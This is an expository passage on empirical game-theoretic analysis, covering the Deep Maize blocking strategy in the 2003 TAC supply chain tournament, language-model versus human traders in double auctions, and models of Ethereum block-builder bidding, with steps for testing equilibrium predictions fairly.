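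### Ruinous price cutting in a supply chain tournament

The 2003 supply chain tournament of the Trading Agent Competition left a clearer record of what researchers expected beforehand and what they worked out later. Six programs at a time ran competing computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days. They bought parts from suppliers that set prices by a fixed formula:

price = base price × (1 − free capacity / (2 × total capacity))

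On the first day suppliers had all their capacity available, so parts cost half the base price. This gave each manufacturer a strong reason to order most of its parts immediately, before it knew how many computers customers would want. If all six did this, they could end up with far too many parts. Having already paid for them, they would then cut computer prices to sell whatever they could, which Wellman and colleagues describe as "ruinous price cutting".

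In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues report that the University of Michigan team expected this from the rules and saw it spread during the early rounds. Before the second semifinal, the team gave its program, Deep Maize, a blocking strategy. On the first day, Deep Maize asked suppliers for 85,000 units of each part, enough for 170 days of production. A supplier had to reserve capacity while it waited for an answer, so it couldn't make attractive offers to other manufacturers that day. Deep Maize then accepted only the small part of the order that the supplier could deliver early.

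The team relied only on intuition and had never tested the strategy against the other entrants. In the second semifinal, manufacturers in Deep Maize's group earned an average of $7.0 million, while those in the other group lost an average of $17.5 million. Initial orders were 61% lower in Deep Maize's group.

The two groups contained different programs, so blocking may not explain the whole difference. Across all the semifinal and final games, average profit was $4.0 million with blocking and −$4.0 million without it, but the difference was only marginally significant. Customer demand also varied a lot between games, and after adjusting for it, Estelle and colleagues estimated average profit at $5.2 million with blocking and −$1.4 million without.

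Researchers built the empirical game after the tournament. Its two strategies were versions of Deep Maize, one with aggressive early ordering and one with ordinary ordering. They simulated each combination at least 30 times, with and without a manufacturer that used blocking. The table gives the equilibria in which every manufacturer uses the same mixture.

| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
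| Probability of aggressive ordering in equilibrium | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Profit in equilibrium | −$9.6 million | $5.9 million or $7.0 million |
| Tournament profit, adjusted for demand | −$1.4 million | $5.2 million |

The game correctly implies that most manufacturers would order aggressively, lose money, and do better once one of them used blocking. It greatly overstates the losses without blocking, perhaps because the real entrants varied more than the game's two versions of one program. The team's informal reasoning passed a change check because the team acted on it before seeing the result, whereas the empirical game explained the result afterwards.

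Estelle and colleagues also solved a game in which every manufacturer could choose blocking, and in equilibrium each chose it with probability 58%. The other finalists had not anticipated the strategy and had only a day to react before the final. The tournament was too short to show whether they would eventually have adopted it.

The organisers later changed the rules several times to discourage early ordering, but the changes did not discourage it enough. In *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006), Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman used simulation to find out why. They concluded that no reasonable value of the main setting they studied would probably have solved the problem. The finding was useful to the organisers, but it too came after the rule changes had failed.

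### Human traders and language models

A mismatch between prediction and record doesn't always mean that the strategy set is wrong. The traders may simply not be playing their best responses. Struski and colleagues compared their language-model traders with the people in Vernon Smith's original 1962 experiment, where the equilibrium is six trades at about $2.00. They measured how far prices strayed from equilibrium with

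α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where P₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around it. At a price of $2.00, an α of 3.5 means that prices typically missed by 7 cents.

| Traders | α in round 1 | α in round 5 | Trades in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 |

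The human traders ended much closer to the equilibrium than any of the language models. GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily but finished about where the humans had started. The comparison is inexact because the human figures appear to come from one session, while each model's are averages over ten.

Results for one model and one set of trading rules don't apply to language models in general. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four older models the same values and costs under five kinds of market. In continuous double auctions, the models achieved 71.5% of the possible gains from trade on average. GPT-5 achieved 89.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 35.2%. When traders instead submitted sealed offers and the market matched them all at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100%.

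An analyst should therefore test a prediction on the kind of trader it is about. A game that describes human traders well may fail for language models, even if its strategy set is adequate for both. Ethereum builders are firms that can spend months studying their results and rewriting their bidding programs, so equilibrium is a more reasonable prediction for them than for a language model trading for five rounds. If traders have only rough estimates of what each strategy earns, logit equilibrium may be a fairer standard than Nash equilibrium, as Kiekintveld found in small games.

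### Why several models can fit the same record

Wang, Huang and colleagues explain the Ethereum pattern without meta-strategies. Their model has two builders that can bid any amount in a first-price auction, and one of them tends to have more valuable blocks. They prove that the stronger builder bids less than the weaker one would for a block of the same value, yet is more likely to win.

This is one of the few auctions between unequal bidders with an exact solution when values are spread evenly. Suppose the stronger builder's private order flow is worth anywhere from 0 to 100, and the weaker builder's from 0 to 60. In equilibrium, when each builder's order flow is worth 60, the stronger builder bids about 26 and the weaker one bids 37.5. The stronger builder still wins 62.5% of auctions overall.

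Data showing that strong builders bid less and win more therefore fit both this model and the meta-strategy game. They may also fit the older game with truthful, adaptive and last-minute bidding, since the workshop paper reported that builders with an order-flow advantage could dominate. The three models assume quite different behaviour during an auction, but total market shares and margins aren't enough to distinguish them.

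It is also easier to match a prediction to observed behavior when a game has several equilibria. In the supply chain game with blocking, manufacturers order aggressively with a probability of 3% in one equilibrium and 99% in another. An analyst who chose between these after seeing the results could claim a correct prediction whether aggressive ordering was rare or nearly universal. If all manufacturers used the same mixture, whatever it was, none could gain more than about $1 million by switching alone, so almost any observed rate of aggressive ordering would be an approximate equilibrium.

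### A fair test

A fair test needs four steps:

1. Before seeing the test data, publish the strategy set, the simulator's settings and the rule for choosing among equilibria.
2. Calibrate the simulator with data from one period and test it on a later one. Include a kind of data that the calibration did not use.
3. Run at least one rival strategy set in the same simulator, and report every equilibrium found for each set.
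4. State in advance which results would count as failure.

For Ethereum, the analyst could estimate order flow from several weeks of winning and losing blocks, then predict market shares and payments to proposers for the next six months. They should compare the prediction errors with those of a forecast of no change. Titan has built about half of all blocks since late 2025, so a model could predict its share accurately without capturing anything about how builders bid.

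A change that affects the competing strategy sets differently would be more informative. For example, a relay could show builders the highest bid slightly later on randomly chosen days. Adaptive builders would respond to out-of-date bids and should win less often, as they did in the 2023 simulations when the relay was slower. Builders that offer a fixed fraction of their private value don't look at rival bids, so the delay shouldn't change what they offer. If real builders' bids did change on those days, a strategy set with only fixed fractions would fail the test.
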